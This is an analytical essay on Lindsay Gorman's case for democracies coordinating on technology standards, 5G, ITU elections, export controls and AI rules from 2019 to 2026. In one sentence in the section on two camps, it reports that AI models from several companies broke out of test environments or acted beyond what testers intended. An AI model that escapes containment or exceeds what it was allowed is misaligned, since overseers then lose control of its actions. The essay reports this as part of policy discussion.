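# Lindsay Gorman's case for democratic technology alliances and coordinated AI standards

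## Why does Gorman want democracies to coordinate on technology?

Lindsay Gorman, a technology-policy analyst and former White House adviser, argues that the United States cannot compete with China on artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies alone, and should work with other democracies to develop, regulate and protect them. Her biography, the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Lindsay Gorman*, lists degrees in physics from Princeton and applied physics from Stanford, experience building self-driving cars for a Pentagon competition, and work as technology adviser to Senator Mark Warner. From 2019 she wrote for the German Marshall Fund (GMF), a think tank that works on relations between the United States and Europe. She left for the Biden White House, where she founded and led the AI work of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, a forum for coordinating technology and trade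 policy. By June 2023 she was back at GMF, and she later became managing director of its technology programme. She had left by July 2026, when the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2026) introduced her as a former managing director. The German Marshall Fund's *Lindsay Gorman* page describes her the same way, and neither organisation names a later post.

Throughout her work, Gorman discusses two policy tools, technical standards and export controls. A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products from different makers work together or meet a common requirement. Without a common standard, mobile operators in the 1980s ran incompatible systems, and a phone from one network could not roam on another. 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, is essentially a standard that sets out which radio frequencies to use and how phones, antennas and base stations pass information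 along. Companies, experts or governments agree on such rules in standards bodies, including 3GPP for mobile networks, the UN's telecommunications agency (the ITU) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). An export control is a legal limit on selling or transferring a technology abroad, which governments usually enforce through licences.

### What autocracies gain from AI

Gorman set out her starting point in *A Silicon Curtain is Descending*, a September 2019 German Marshall Fund essay for a collection on the legacy of 1989. She thought China had already disproved the idea that more connection brings more freedom, which many people had taken from the fall of the Berlin Wall. China's government had built censorship into the internet from the beginning. She expected that AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and the internet's own infrastructure could be used for control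 as easily as for openness. She also argued that democracies start with two disadvantages in AI.

One reason is the data used to train AI. Gorman described AI systems as, at root, classifiers, which learn to tell one kind of thing from another by studying many labelled examples. A self-driving car learns to recognise a stoplight from images that people have marked as containing one or not, and a facial-recognition system improves with every extra picture of a face. A state with weak privacy law can collect more of those pictures, and a state with weak labour protection can fill "labeling factories" with people who tag them for long hours on little pay. Gorman extended the point to genetics, citing Russia's plan to give every citizen a "genetic passport" by 2025.

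Democracies' other handicap is that they have to explain their decisions. Suppose an AI system weighs a hundred factors and turns down a loan application. Gorman wrote that even its engineers mostly cannot say why. A government that answers to courts and voters will struggle to use such a system widely, while one that answers to neither can accept the decision without an explanation.

Gorman proposed that democracies work with like-minded nations to recognise and counter these weaknesses, invest jointly in research that removes them, and champion ethical frameworks and standards that fit liberal values. Such research includes "privacy-preserving" machine learning, which aims to learn from data without exposing the people in it, and "explainable AI", which aims to give reasons for its outputs. The research proposal is the most distinctive of the three because it would let democracies keep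 their privacy laws and still compete. But the essay does little to explain why the investment has to be joint, since one country could fund privacy-preserving methods and publish them for every other democracy to use.

The better argument for acting together is Gorman's worry about "teetering states", countries that are neither democracies nor authoritarian satellites. After 1989 such countries had an economic reason to move towards the liberal side. If that side no longer offers better technology and faster growth, it has only its moral case to persuade them with. Gorman did not predict that liberal countries would lose the technological contest outright.

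### From networks to norms

A year later, in *A Future Internet For Democracies*, Gorman (2020) divided the coming internet into three layers. Infrastructure is the networks and their protocols. Applications, such as driverless cars, smart factories and city cameras, run on those networks and use the data, often with AI. Governance is the set of rules and habits that come with the technology, especially about who may watch whom. She claims that dominance in infrastructure creates dominance in applications, and that both then influence governance.

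The clearest example is Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment. In a marketing document, the company described street lamps that would carry both small mobile base stations and surveillance cameras, so that every lit area could also be watched. A buyer would get the network and the police cameras in a single purchase. Gorman also cited the Brazilian state of Bahia, which was putting $100 million into a police command centre with Huawei technology. In a Huawei promotional video, the state's head of public safety promised arrests before any crime, as "a preventive measure".

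This evidence fits the claim but does not establish which was the cause and which the effect. Bahia's government wanted predictive policing and found a company that sold it. The example does not show that Chinese networks came first and created the demand. Much of the material is also advertising, and Gorman herself noted that fusing so many sources of data is technically difficult. The governance step has since gained some support. After a round of AI summits in the summer of 2026, the Brookings Institution reported that China aims to build an alternative set of institutions for governing AI.

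If the three-layer account is right, a policy focused only on espionage will miss most of the danger, and American policy in 2020 focused mainly on espionage. US officials urged allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks because Beijing could use the equipment to read secret traffic. European governments looked for proof, and in January 2020 the head of France's cybersecurity agency said there was no "smoking gun". Gorman's answer was that a supplier can add a flaw later through a software update, and that British inspectors had admitted they could not confirm that the code they reviewed was the code running in British networks. But she thought espionage was the wrong focus, because a network that kept every state secret safe would still leave three other problems.

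One reason is commercial theft. Gorman cited an American commission's estimate that stolen trade secrets cost the US economy between $180 billion and $540 billion a year, though that range is very wide and covers thieves of every nationality. Another is dependence, because a government with influence over a supplier could threaten to shut a network down. Her example was Vietnam, where Chinese investors froze energy projects and hackers with links to China attacked airports during disputes over the South China Sea. The frozen projects are a fair example of leverage through ownership, but the airport attacks are weaker evidence because hackers can break into equipment of any make. The last reason is the spread of surveillance practices to third countries. In January 2020, Britain reached a compromise that barred Huawei from the sensitive parts of its network and capped the company at 35 per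 cent of the access network. This addressed spying and, through the cap, some of the dependence, but it didn't affect Huawei's sales to foreign buyers such as the police in Bahia, Brazil.

### Reasons to act together

Gorman's first reason is that when the United States acts alone against a foreign company, it looks as if it is protecting its own firms. A rule that many countries share, and that names no company, is harder to dismiss as protectionism. She pointed to the Prague Proposals, a set of criteria for secure 5G that came out of a conference in the Czech Republic. One criterion is whether a supplier's home country has the rule of law.

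Her second reason is that allies are ahead in many areas. Australia banned Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE from 5G in August 2018, well before most of Europe had reached a decision. When Belgian operators dropped Huawei in October 2020, they turned to two European companies, Nokia and Ericsson. The United States had no comparable supplier. Gorman later told Congress that the North American companies Lucent and Nortel dominated the telecommunications market in the 1990s, but by 2008 Lucent had been sold and Nortel was bankrupt.

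That account comes from the German Marshall Fund's *Ensuring US Leadership in the Critical and Emerging Technologies*, her July 2023 statement to the House Select Committee on competition with China. The statement also contains her third reason. She said America's advantages included open innovation, talent from home and abroad, an "attractive if imperfect power of example", and a network of allies and partners "that China lacks". She also said Beijing tries to divide democracies and deal with them one at a time. Denmark received economic threats over its 5G decision, and its defence minister responded by expressing a preference for suppliers from allied countries.

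Gorman's point about allies needs qualifying, because China has many customers even if it has few allies. In the same statement, she said Huawei's 5G technology was in more than 50 countries, and these customers have their own reasons to resist a campaign against their supplier.

Gorman's 2019 essay dwelt on what democracies lack, but in her 2023 statement she was more optimistic, telling Congress that the United States holds "an incredibly strong hand". She still reported that China led in 37 of the 44 technologies that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute tracks, while warning that no definitive count exists. She attributed past American success to public money. The self-driving car competition she had entered in 2007 was a government project, and she credited public research programmes in the United States and Europe with almost all the science behind the iPhone. She therefore asked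 for a deliberate industrial policy, along with export controls and investment screening that allies would share.

Gorman distinguishes democratic from authoritarian technology policy by how governments treat data and people. In 2020 she wrote that "authoritarian mimicry" would not secure an open internet. She wanted Congress to pass a national data protection law because she saw how a country stores, accesses and shares data as central to the difference between democracy and autocracy. Her distinction allows state spending, for which she could cite decades of American precedent, despite the obvious objection that subsidies and controls are how Beijing competes.

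### Do the 2019 claims about data and explanation still hold?

The data claim is now a poor general account of AI. The leading systems of 2026 are large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text in enormous unlabelled collections, rather than classifiers that depend on people tagging road signs. Human feedback still shapes them, but computing power now limits them more than labelled data does. Jordan Schneider, who edits the newsletter ChinaTalk, put compute at the centre of the contest in The Spillover's *Jordan Schneider Thinks the Real AI Race Is About Compute, Not Models* (2026). Gorman's former colleague Josh Rudolph, in the German Marshall Fund's *Governance of One, Accountability for None* (November 2026), wrote that democracies lead autocracies in AI "largely thanks to the chips Nvidia designs".

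An advantage in personal data did not put autocracies ahead, but it may still matter a lot in fields centered on such data, such as facial recognition and genetics. In 2023, Gorman said that China led in AI surveillance.

Gorman was right that AI decisions are hard to explain, but less right about the consequences. Nobody can yet fully trace why a large model gives a particular answer. A model will now write out reasons on request, but those reasons need not match the computation that produced the answer, so the refused loan applicant is not much better off. Yet this difficulty did not stop American companies from building the leading models and selling them widely. In her 2019 essay, Gorman described autocracies as free of such burdens, but in 2023 she told Congress that Chinese chatbots must satisfy strict censorship and promote "core socialist values". Developers under that rule have to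 control what a model will say, which is hard for much the same reasons that explaining its answers is hard.

There is still a case for coordination, but it shifts from pooling research on privacy to managing the supply of chips, where the need for partners is easier to see. Rudolph counts European allies with an interest in the chip supply chain among democracies' advantages over autocracies.

### Are there really two camps?

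The division of the world into democracies and autocracies is harder to defend. Gorman's 2020 report mentions 63 countries that had bought Chinese-made AI surveillance equipment, including the established democracies France and Spain. Spain had also given Huawei a security clearance that June, and Ireland's largest operator was going ahead with Huawei radio equipment. Gorman called countries in between "teetering states" and later "digital deciders", a term she borrowed from other researchers for partly free states such as Thailand, Kenya and Ecuador. She criticised democracies for neglecting these countries and wanted a development policy that would offer them applications as well as finance. Both terms imply that such countries will eventually choose a side, but a government may do better by buying from both and playing one supplier against the other.

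Some democracies also distrust American suppliers. The 2020 report's reasoning applies to any foreign company whose government can order it to cut customers off. In June 2026 Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that the AI company Anthropic was negotiating with the Trump administration over lifting export controls on its latest models. To a customer abroad, that looks much like the dependence Gorman warned about, but on Washington instead of Beijing. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Senator Kirsten Gillibrand complained that the administration's AI policy was "pushing the world to Chinese alternatives". At the Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic digital relations* event in September, European and American policymakers discussed how concerns about sovereignty were reshaping their digital relationship.

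Other critics reject the idea of an AI race between the US and China. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology strategist at the Asia Society Policy Institute, is the guest on the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. In July 2026, on a stage in Chicago, he and Gorman discussed whether there is a race. Kyle Chan, R. David Edelman and Ryan Hass had addressed the same question a month earlier in the Brookings Institution's *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026). If there is no race, Gorman's case loses much of its urgency, because she assumes that one side's lead puts the other at a disadvantage.

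The German Marshall Fund's own writers have also complicated the case for an alliance of democracies. In *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (September 2026), Dylan Welch listed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot that had broken out of their test environments or acted beyond what their testers intended. Welch wanted Washington and Beijing to start building channels for handling such risks, which an alliance of democracies cannot do by itself. Rudolph, drawing on a book by Ben Buchanan and Tantum Collins, argued that the hardest conflicts over AI are within democracies. His example was Nvidia, whose board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November 2026 after President Trump dialled into its meeting. Rudolph compared this to how a personalist regime settles things.

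Gorman's closest reply has to be pieced together from earlier texts. She never claimed that democracies behave well, and in her 2023 statement she accused American firms of having at times "aided and abetted" Chinese surveillance. She judged Huawei by whether a company could legally refuse its government's demands. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges companies to comply, and she thought it fanciful that any of them could meaningfully say no. An American company can go to court, though the Nvidia affair shows that this may matter little when the company would rather please the president. But the affair also led within weeks to congressional hearings and a subpoena from California's attorney general, and nothing similar would happen in Beijing. The distinction between the two systems therefore survives, but it cannot guarantee that democracies will trust one another enough to act as a bloc.

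### Main texts, 2019 to 2026

- September 2019: *A Silicon Curtain is Descending*, essay
- June 2020: "How Democracies Can Win the Information Contest", with Laura Rosenberger, an article that the Alliance for Securing Democracy cites as a forerunner of the October report
- October 2020: *A Future Internet For Democracies*, report with 47 recommendations
- July 2023: statement to the House Select Committee
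- January 2024: testimony to the Senate, which takes up export controls
- July 2026: public discussion with Graylin at the Chicago Council on Global Affairs

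## How would allies coordinate in the bodies that set technical standards?

Gorman's main example of why democracies should work together on standards is a 2016 dispute over error-correcting codes. *The U.S. Needs to Get in the Standards Game* (Gorman, 2020), an article for the national security site Lawfare, describes how the standards body 3GPP chose the codes for 5G mobile networks. Radio noise changes some of the bits in any transmission, so the sender adds extra bits, calculated from the message, that let the receiver find and correct the errors.

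Qualcomm, an American chip designer, led support for low-density parity-check codes (LDPC). With these, the sender adds extra bits so that many small groups of bits each add up to an even number. If noise flips one bit, the groups containing it add up to odd numbers, so the receiver can work out which bit to change back. Huawei led support for polar codes, which combine the bits so that some positions become almost immune to noise and others almost useless. The sender puts the message in the good positions and fills the bad ones with values the receiver already knows. A third proposal, turbo codes, lost.

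### What happened in the 5G votes

According to Gorman, 3GPP first adopted LDPC, and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo voted for it. Lenovo then faced an online outcry in China over its "unpatriotic vote". Months later it backed polar codes for a second part of the standard, and 3GPP adopted them. Gorman quoted Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, on the need for Chinese companies to be united, and presented the episode as part of a state-led campaign to win in standards bodies.

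Lenovo changed sides between the two votes, which Caixin Global's *Patriotic Storm Trips Up Lenovo* (2018) dates to October and November 2016. The outcry cannot have been the reason, because according to TechNode (2018) it began in May 2018, when a post about the first vote spread on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu.

Chinese companies were also less united than they are in the story. The October vote was about the data channel, which carries what users send and receive. TechNode reported that only Huawei voted for polar codes alone, while most Chinese manufacturers wanted to combine polar codes and LDPC. The November vote was about the control channel, which carries the short messages that tell a phone how and when to transmit. 5G uses LDPC for data and polar codes for control. Lenovo vice president Huang Ying called this a compromise in an account that appears in China Policy's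 *global 5G standards*, and 3GPP's public record supports that account.

Some evidence still points to national loyalty. Huang said that, between the two meetings, Huawei and Lenovo discussed their differences. Liu wrote that Lenovo had considered the country's overall industrial cooperation, and admitted that the company had done very little technical work on polar codes. But talks between two companies do not show that the state directed the result. In her October 2020 report, Gorman attributed the adoption of polar codes to "coordinated action and pressure from the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party), but the votes alone do not support that claim.

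Better evidence of coordination came in 2021, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese participants at two telecoms meetings had orders to vote for Huawei's proposal. Sheehan and Feldgoise's Carnegie Endowment paper, *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (2023), called this a blatant violation of the norms and rules of standards bodies.

### Licence fees and rules of use

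One of Gorman's two reasons why governments should care about such technical choices is money. Anyone who follows a standard must license its standard-essential patents, so the patents' owners earn fees from competitors' products. Qualcomm made $5.2 billion from technology licensing in 2018, more than a fifth of its revenue. By February 2019 Chinese companies held 36 per cent of the standard-essential patents for 5G. Huawei held 1,529, the most of any company, so a country that bans Huawei's equipment still pays Huawei for its patents.

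This argument has held up well. Galante and Feldman wrote in *Technical Standards* (2025) that Huawei now earns more in licence fees than it pays. The harm is commercial, though, because a licence fee gives Huawei no access to anyone's network. It also falls unevenly on allies, since a democracy with no large patent holders of its own pays a foreign company whether the standard favours Qualcomm or Huawei.

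Gorman's other reason is that a standard can influence how people use a technology. Her examples come from the ITU, where governments are the voting members:

- **Street lights:** In June 2019 the ITU adopted a design from the Chinese companies ZTE and China Mobile. It includes the ability to "add video monitoring capabilities when deploying smart street lights".
- **Facial recognition:** A draft standard required databases to store details such as birthmarks, race and skin colour. Its suggested uses included police surveillance of public spaces and "black list alarms" for suspects in schools, temples and hospitals.
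- **"New IP":** In September 2019 Huawei proposed replacing the basic protocol that carries internet traffic. Gorman warned that the new design would give governments more control over access and personal data, including through "shut-up commands" that could silence an activist.

The facial-recognition draft is the clearest of these, since anyone following it would have to record race. The street-light standard allows for cameras but doesn't require them. New IP would have mattered most, but Western governments opposed it. In June 2022 Huawei proposed a related system called IPv6+, which met similar resistance, according to PISM's *A New Opening Appears in the International Telecommunications Union* (2022).

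Sheehan and Feldgoise doubt that ITU standards are widely adopted. They found that many companies consider the agency's standards work too political and have stopped taking part in it or following the standards it produces. But they also describe how China can use the ITU even if other countries don't adopt its standards. World trade rules require countries to base their product rules on international standards where these exist. China can pass a domestic standard through the ITU, then require foreign companies to meet it in the Chinese market because it is now "international".

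### Does China control the standards bodies?

In an October 2020 report, Gorman found that China outnumbers the United States "nearly two-to-one" in participation in and leadership of critical standards work. The participation figure comes from 3GPP, which had 174 full voting members based in China and 93 in the United States, counting companies, universities and government research institutes. The leadership figure comes from the ITU's standardisation arm, ITU-T, where Chinese members chaired twice as many focus groups on future internet technologies as Americans did. Focus groups do early work that can feed into later standards. Gorman acknowledged that American members outnumbered Chinese members in the ITU as a whole.

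Other counts support the trend. China's share of chair and vice-chair posts at 3GPP rose from 19 per cent in 2017 to 36 per cent in 2021, according to SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standardisation for European standards bodies. 9DASHLINE's *How China became the standard maker* found that China also headed more ITU study groups than any other country. China's standing at ISO was more mixed. Sheehan and Feldgoise ranked it third for committee participation in 2021, but only sixth for the number of committee secretariats it ran. Galante and Feldman reported that by 2025 China belonged to more ISO technical committees than the United States, Germany, France, Britain or Japan.

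Having many members does not easily give a country control, however. Huang said a proposal at 3GPP needs more than 71 per cent of the votes. If all 174 Chinese members and all 93 American members voted along national lines, and nobody else voted, the Chinese side would have 65 per cent and its proposal would still fail. European, Japanese and Korean votes would reduce its share further. A bloc of that size can stop a rival's proposal much more easily than it can pass its own, so everyone has a reason to settle for a compromise like the one in 2016.

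The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes a broader objection in *America's National Security Concerns Over China Shouldn't Imperil Its Leadership* (2023). A chair can shape the agenda and decide who speaks when, but cannot make members approve a proposal. ITIF thinks influence comes mainly from writing a good early draft, because later negotiations start from that text. Chinese companies submit a lot of proposals, many of them poor, partly because their government pays for each one. ITIF also cites a study of 3GPP which found that contributions from Chinese latecomers were significantly less likely to succeed than those from established companies.

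ITIF probably understates the chairs' influence. Setting the agenda gives them real power, and Baron and Kanevskaia's *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations* (2021) describes working-group chairs as having a "pivotal role" even though many are affiliated with companies that have a stake in the result. Still, Gorman's figures measure presence, and she offers little evidence of how often that presence changed a standard.

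Sheehan and Feldgoise looked for evidence of undue Chinese influence in the submissions that 15 American private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations, made to the US standards institute, NIST, in 2021. Only one described a case, and two others said the concern existed. The sample is small, and some groups may have kept quiet to protect their members' business in China. But standards professionals also told Sheehan and Feldgoise privately that manipulation is the exception.

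They also argue that most international standards are voluntary, so if someone forces through a bad one, the industry can ignore it and build something else. They accept that this protection is weak for 5G, because a phone that ignores the common standard will not connect, and they single out the ITU-T as easier to manipulate than other bodies. Gorman drew nearly all her examples from 5G and the ITU-T. Her concern is well founded there, but she had little basis for extending it to standards bodies in general.

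### What Gorman wanted allies to do

Gorman's October report proposed that a group of democracies such as the D10 coordinate the response. On standards, she wanted them to:

- monitor the proceedings of 3GPP, the ITU and ISO together, looking for bloc action that favours Chinese companies or authoritarian internet rules
- share information and coordinate before key meetings on standards that affect democratic governance
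- agree on a minimum set of norms for a democratic internet
- put people from democracies into leadership posts, including in focus groups
- distinguish the areas where companies can continue to lead from those that need national and international coordination

The last of these is the hardest, and Gorman left it mostly to the State Department and NIST. Her rule was that companies should usually argue for particular technical features and patents, while governments counter coordinated attempts to manipulate the process. She did not apply it consistently. The same report asked NIST to study whether later versions of 5G could use an alternative to polar codes. A government agency would then have been reconsidering a technical choice because of who had backed it, which is what she criticised China for.

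Her critics accept some of her proposals. Sheehan and Feldgoise want the United States and its allies to track attempted manipulation together. ITIF supports sharing information with like-minded countries. Both want tax relief for the cost of standards work, since sending one engineer to the meetings can cost $300,000 a year. Gorman proposed such relief for smaller technology companies.

They most fear a policy that was not on Gorman's list, the US Commerce Department's restrictions on dealings with Huawei. When the department imposed them, it did not clearly exempt standards meetings. ITIF reported that American companies then left some standards bodies for fear of breaking the law, and that several Chinese firms set up parallel efforts in China, many of them closed to foreigners.

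Changing voting rules can deal with some abuses without any alliance. 3GPP's *Elections and Technical Votes* describes a system that lets at most 16 members from the same corporate group vote in a ballot. This limits any company, from any country, that tries to fill a meeting with its subsidiaries. It would not have affected Lenovo's switch, because Lenovo and Huawei are separate companies.

### The ITU elections of 2022 and 2026

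Allies have made the most visible progress on leadership posts. In *Why Biden and Blinken Are Backing a Candidate*, published the day before the ITU elected a new head in September 2022, Gorman (2022) explained why the White House cared about the result. The American Doreen Bogdan-Martin was running against Rashid Ismailov, who had worked for both the Russian government and Huawei. The incumbent, Houlin Zhao of China, had used the post to promote China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme.

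Gorman noted the paradox that the United States was campaigning to lead the ITU so that it could keep most internet standards out of it. Engineers develop those standards in bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, where governments have no special authority. Russia and China wanted to move more of that work to the ITU, where each state has one vote. Gorman called the ITU election a "first litmus test" of which side was winning.

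Bogdan-Martin won by 139 votes to 25, according to The Record's *US candidate defeats Russian rival to head UN tech agency* (2022). The vote was a clear success for the American campaign, but it was not a good test of opinion about the internet because Russia had invaded Ukraine seven months earlier, and many governments had reason to reject any Russian candidate. A Chinese opponent, or one from a developing country with similar views, would have made the vote a better test.

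The ITU's members re-elected Bogdan-Martin in Doha in November 2026 with 164 of 173 votes (Telecompaper, *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*). Seizo Onoe of Japan heads standardisation, Eric Fournier of France heads radiocommunication and Nele Leosk of Estonia heads development, while Adel Darwish of Bahrain is deputy secretary-general. Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, wrote that this leaves democracies in control of the leadership, although Bahrain is a monarchy. She also reported that Europe and the Trump administration are cooperating at the ITU despite their strained relations elsewhere.

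Alexander thinks the fight over internet governance is fading. She gives much of the credit to the US government's 2016 decision to give up its oversight of ICANN, the body that manages internet addresses. She ran that transition for the government, so she is not a neutral judge of it. If she is right, the United States strengthened its position partly by giving up control, a different approach from competing for posts.

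China also remains active in the ITU. It kept its seat on the governing council, and in 2027 a Chinese expert, Cheng Jianjun, is due to chair the board that interprets the radio rules, according to Xinhua's *中国成功连任国际电信联盟理事国* (2026).

Winning ITU elections also does little unless allies send people to do the work. The think tank ITIF reported in *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Strategy for Technical Standards* (October 2023) that recent American delegations to ITU meetings were no larger than Saudi Arabia's and smaller than Australia's. ITIF otherwise agreed with Gorman about the ITU, and wanted allies to use their posts there to keep AI, quantum computing and smart cities off its standards agenda.

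### AI standards in 2025 and 2026

Most international work on AI standards takes place in SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. Gorman wanted the State Department to promote a human rights framework there as early as 2020. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 from December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, including how it assigns responsibility and assesses risks. Unlike a 5G standard, it is easy to ignore, because two companies' AI models can exchange text even if neither company follows it.

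European law gives AI standards more force. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows the official European standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. A company that chooses another method has to prove compliance itself, so the argument that standards are voluntary is much weaker here. The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline and the work continued into 2026.

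ITIF found allies cooperating badly in standards bodies. In 2023 it accused the EU of deliberately excluding experts from American firms that had long contributed to European standards, and of taking an "isolationist and protectionist approach to AI". The EU can reasonably answer that standards tied to its own law should not depend on foreign companies. But Gorman's plan assumes that democracies will want each other's engineers to help write their standards. ITIF also complained that the Biden administration criticised Chinese protectionism in standards while avoiding the subject with Europe.

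In the United States, NIST publishes guidance and supports industry-led standards. In 2025 it began a trial of "zero drafts", early texts on AI topics that it writes with public input and then offers to standards bodies. If ITIF is right about the power of a first draft, this could increase American influence more than holding several committee chairs would. Galante and Feldman still consider NIST's role too narrowly technical and want a strategy that connects its work to foreign policy. They point out that a vendor can call its AI model "safe" or "resilient" and nobody has an authoritative way to check. Someone would have to develop a reliable test before allies could vote together on a standard for such claims.

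Governments have some channels for coordinating. The Biden administration's standards strategy described an International Standards Cooperation Network, through which officials from like-minded countries would share what they see in standards meetings. The US-EU Trade and Technology Council and the Quad, which joins the United States with Japan, India and Australia, also took up standards. ITIF judged that their work was unclear or limited to easy subjects, and that the companies that employ most of the experts had little involvement.

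Gorman was more positive about both groups in her February 2024 testimony to a House subcommittee, *Securing Communications Networks from Foreign Adversaries*. She said they had made progress on 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, and asked Congress to fund them for five to ten years so that they could survive "changing political winds". She also noted that Europe's 6G industry association had signed cooperation agreements with both the American-led Next G Alliance and China's 6G promotion group.

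## Which countries should coordinate, and on what shared AI rules?

Between 2020 and 2023, Gorman moved from favoring a new club of democracies to favoring existing government forums. In April 2020, she asked the United States to work with "democratic allies" on standards but named no grouping. By October she had chosen the D10, a group Britain proposed that year, made up of the G7 countries plus Australia, India and South Korea.

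### The D10 and rival designs

In the October report's summary, published by the Alliance for Securing Democracy, Gorman gave the D10 three jobs besides monitoring standards bodies:

- **A "Trusted Internet" standard:** The D10 would turn the Prague Proposals into a shared standard for 5G and 6G networks, with plans for phasing out suppliers that fail it. The OECD, a club of mostly wealthy democracies, would consider the standard when deciding whether to admit new members.
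- **A summit on applications:** Governments would draft democratic principles for what runs on the networks, including a checklist for judging information apps.
- **Three joint research centres:** These would study infrastructure, applications and governance, and would be spread across North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific.

The OECD idea is the strongest part of the plan because it gives outsiders a reason to comply. A country that wants to join the OECD would have to think about its network suppliers, whereas it could ignore a statement of principles without consequence.

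The membership suited the plan less well. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Open Internet on the Brink* (2021) named the same ten countries as founders of a similar alliance for internet security: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The list leaves out Finland and Sweden, home to Nokia and Ericsson, which were the main alternatives to Huawei. It also includes India, where the authorities often shut down the internet during protests, a practice that is hard to reconcile with a standard for a free and open internet.

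Other think tanks wanted to choose members by technical strength as well as democracy. In October 2020 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published *Common Code*, written with German and Japanese research institutes, which called for an alliance of "the world's tech-leading democracies" (CNAS 2020). The alliance would cover research, supply chains, standards, export controls and the misuse of technology by illiberal governments. At the launch, Martijn Rasser of CNAS said that no existing grouping was equipped for the task. Gorman's plan required less new organisation, since governments can hold a summit and fund research centres without a permanent body.

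The Atlantic Council's *Toward a Democratic Technology Alliance* (2022) divided the work among several groups. A D-10 would be a small core group for general strategy. A larger Alliance of Democracies, possibly a standing body, would grow out of President Biden's democracy summits. The Democratic Technology Alliance would concentrate on winning the race for advanced technologies. This division avoids giving one group every task, but many of the same governments would have to staff all three.

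All these designs face the problem of how to treat the countries they leave out. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Should Democracies Confront China's Digital Rise* objected that a club of ten or twelve would exclude "swing states" such as Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil, where much of the competition takes place. This objection is awkward for Gorman, who had criticised democracies for neglecting such countries. The Council also doubted that members could reconcile their differing views on technology.

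The Observer Research Foundation's *The case for an alliance of techno-democracies* argued that if democracies rely on many small coalitions that do not coordinate, each may write its own rules, which could cause the fragmentation they want to prevent. A chapter published by IE University expected a patchwork anyway, at least in the short term, because governments would find practical cooperation easier than building one large alliance.

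Democracies first coordinated on technology through a patchwork of groups. In 2021 Britain invited Australia, India and South Korea to the G7 summit as guests, but the ten countries did not form a lasting technology body. *Toward T12* (Goodman, 2021) found the outlines of the Biden administration's approach in its statements with the G7, the Quad and the EU, while outside experts were still calling for a "T10" or "T12".

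Gorman's own writing moved in the same direction. *China's Data Ambitions* (Gorman, 2021) called for a "risk-based and multilateral" approach and did not mention the D10. As an example of what a meeting of democracies can do, she cited the 2019 conference that produced the Prague Proposals, which informed governments about risky suppliers and left each to decide for itself.

### The turn to existing forums

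Gorman had worked in these forums before she testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. She had held a White House role in the US-EU Trade and Technology Council (TTC) and headed the US delegation to a Quad project on "horizon scanning", which means looking ahead for important new technologies. In her testimony, *The United States, Europe, and China* (2023), Gorman treated the TTC as the main vehicle for cooperation. She also expected its AI work to feed into the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 had just announced.

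A forum of two partners, the United States and Europe, is easier to run than a club of ten, but Gorman described three differences between them. Competition with China drove American technology policy, while Europe mainly wanted a strong position of its own. Europeans still distrusted the United States, especially its technology companies. The United States had gone further with export controls and investment screening, while Europe had concentrated on rules that apply to companies of every nationality.

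Gorman thought the United States and Europe should borrow from each other on that last point. She again recommended a national data privacy law for the United States that would cover all companies, as Europe's does. European governments were starting to see that neutral rules have limits when the product is a 5G network. In her 2021 essay, she had explained that a privacy law is not enough because it relies on users' consent, and ordinary users cannot be expected to weigh a national security risk before installing an app. She had therefore suggested extra scrutiny for platforms from a few designated countries.

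Gorman called her goal "allied competitiveness". She said Washington and Brussels had reached a "side-by-side alignment", in which they saw similar risks and were considering similar tools, and that they should now use those tools in partnership. The German Marshall Fund's *Allied Coordination and Competitiveness* later gave a nearly circular definition of the idea as turning shared values into policy through "allied" measures. The testimony has better examples, such as a joint centre to measure how much technology leaks to China.

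Critics of the TTC said it was slow and its agreements weren't binding. Gorman replied that new international bodies take time even when leaders on both sides support them, and that the officials' enthusiasm mattered. She called the TTC "connective tissue" and pointed out that the EU and India had copied the model.

Both sides could cite the TTC's record by then. Its ten working groups had jointly analysed AI's effects on labour, produced technical recommendations for smart electricity grids, and were drafting a shared plan for 6G research. These are useful documents for a body less than two years old, but none obliged a government or a company to change anything. The Indian copy shows that another government liked the format, but not that the format produced results.

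Gorman was already asking Congress for five to ten years of funding, as she would again in 2024. Here she wanted it as a dedicated budget line for the TTC. She noted that the 2024 election season would bring protectionism back into the debate. She was right about the danger, but her remedy was weaker, because a new president might not want to negotiate even if funding kept the staff and meetings going.

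### What AI rules could allies share?

The largest gap was between European law and American advice. The European Parliament had adopted its position on the AI Act the day before Gorman testified. She described a system that sorts uses of AI into four tiers:

- **Unacceptable risk:** The law bans uses such as social scoring, the manipulation of behaviour and real-time remote identification of people by their faces or bodies.
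- **High risk:** Developers must assess a system before selling it and throughout its life. This tier covers AI in regulated products such as cars and medical devices, and AI used in areas such as policing, education and public services.
- **Limited risk:** Systems such as chatbots have transparency duties.
- **Minimal or no risk:** Most applications are in this tier, and anyone may use them freely.

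The Parliament's version also had separate requirements for general-purpose AI, such as large language models. The United States also took a risk-based approach in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and listed harms and protections in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, but neither document was binding on American companies.

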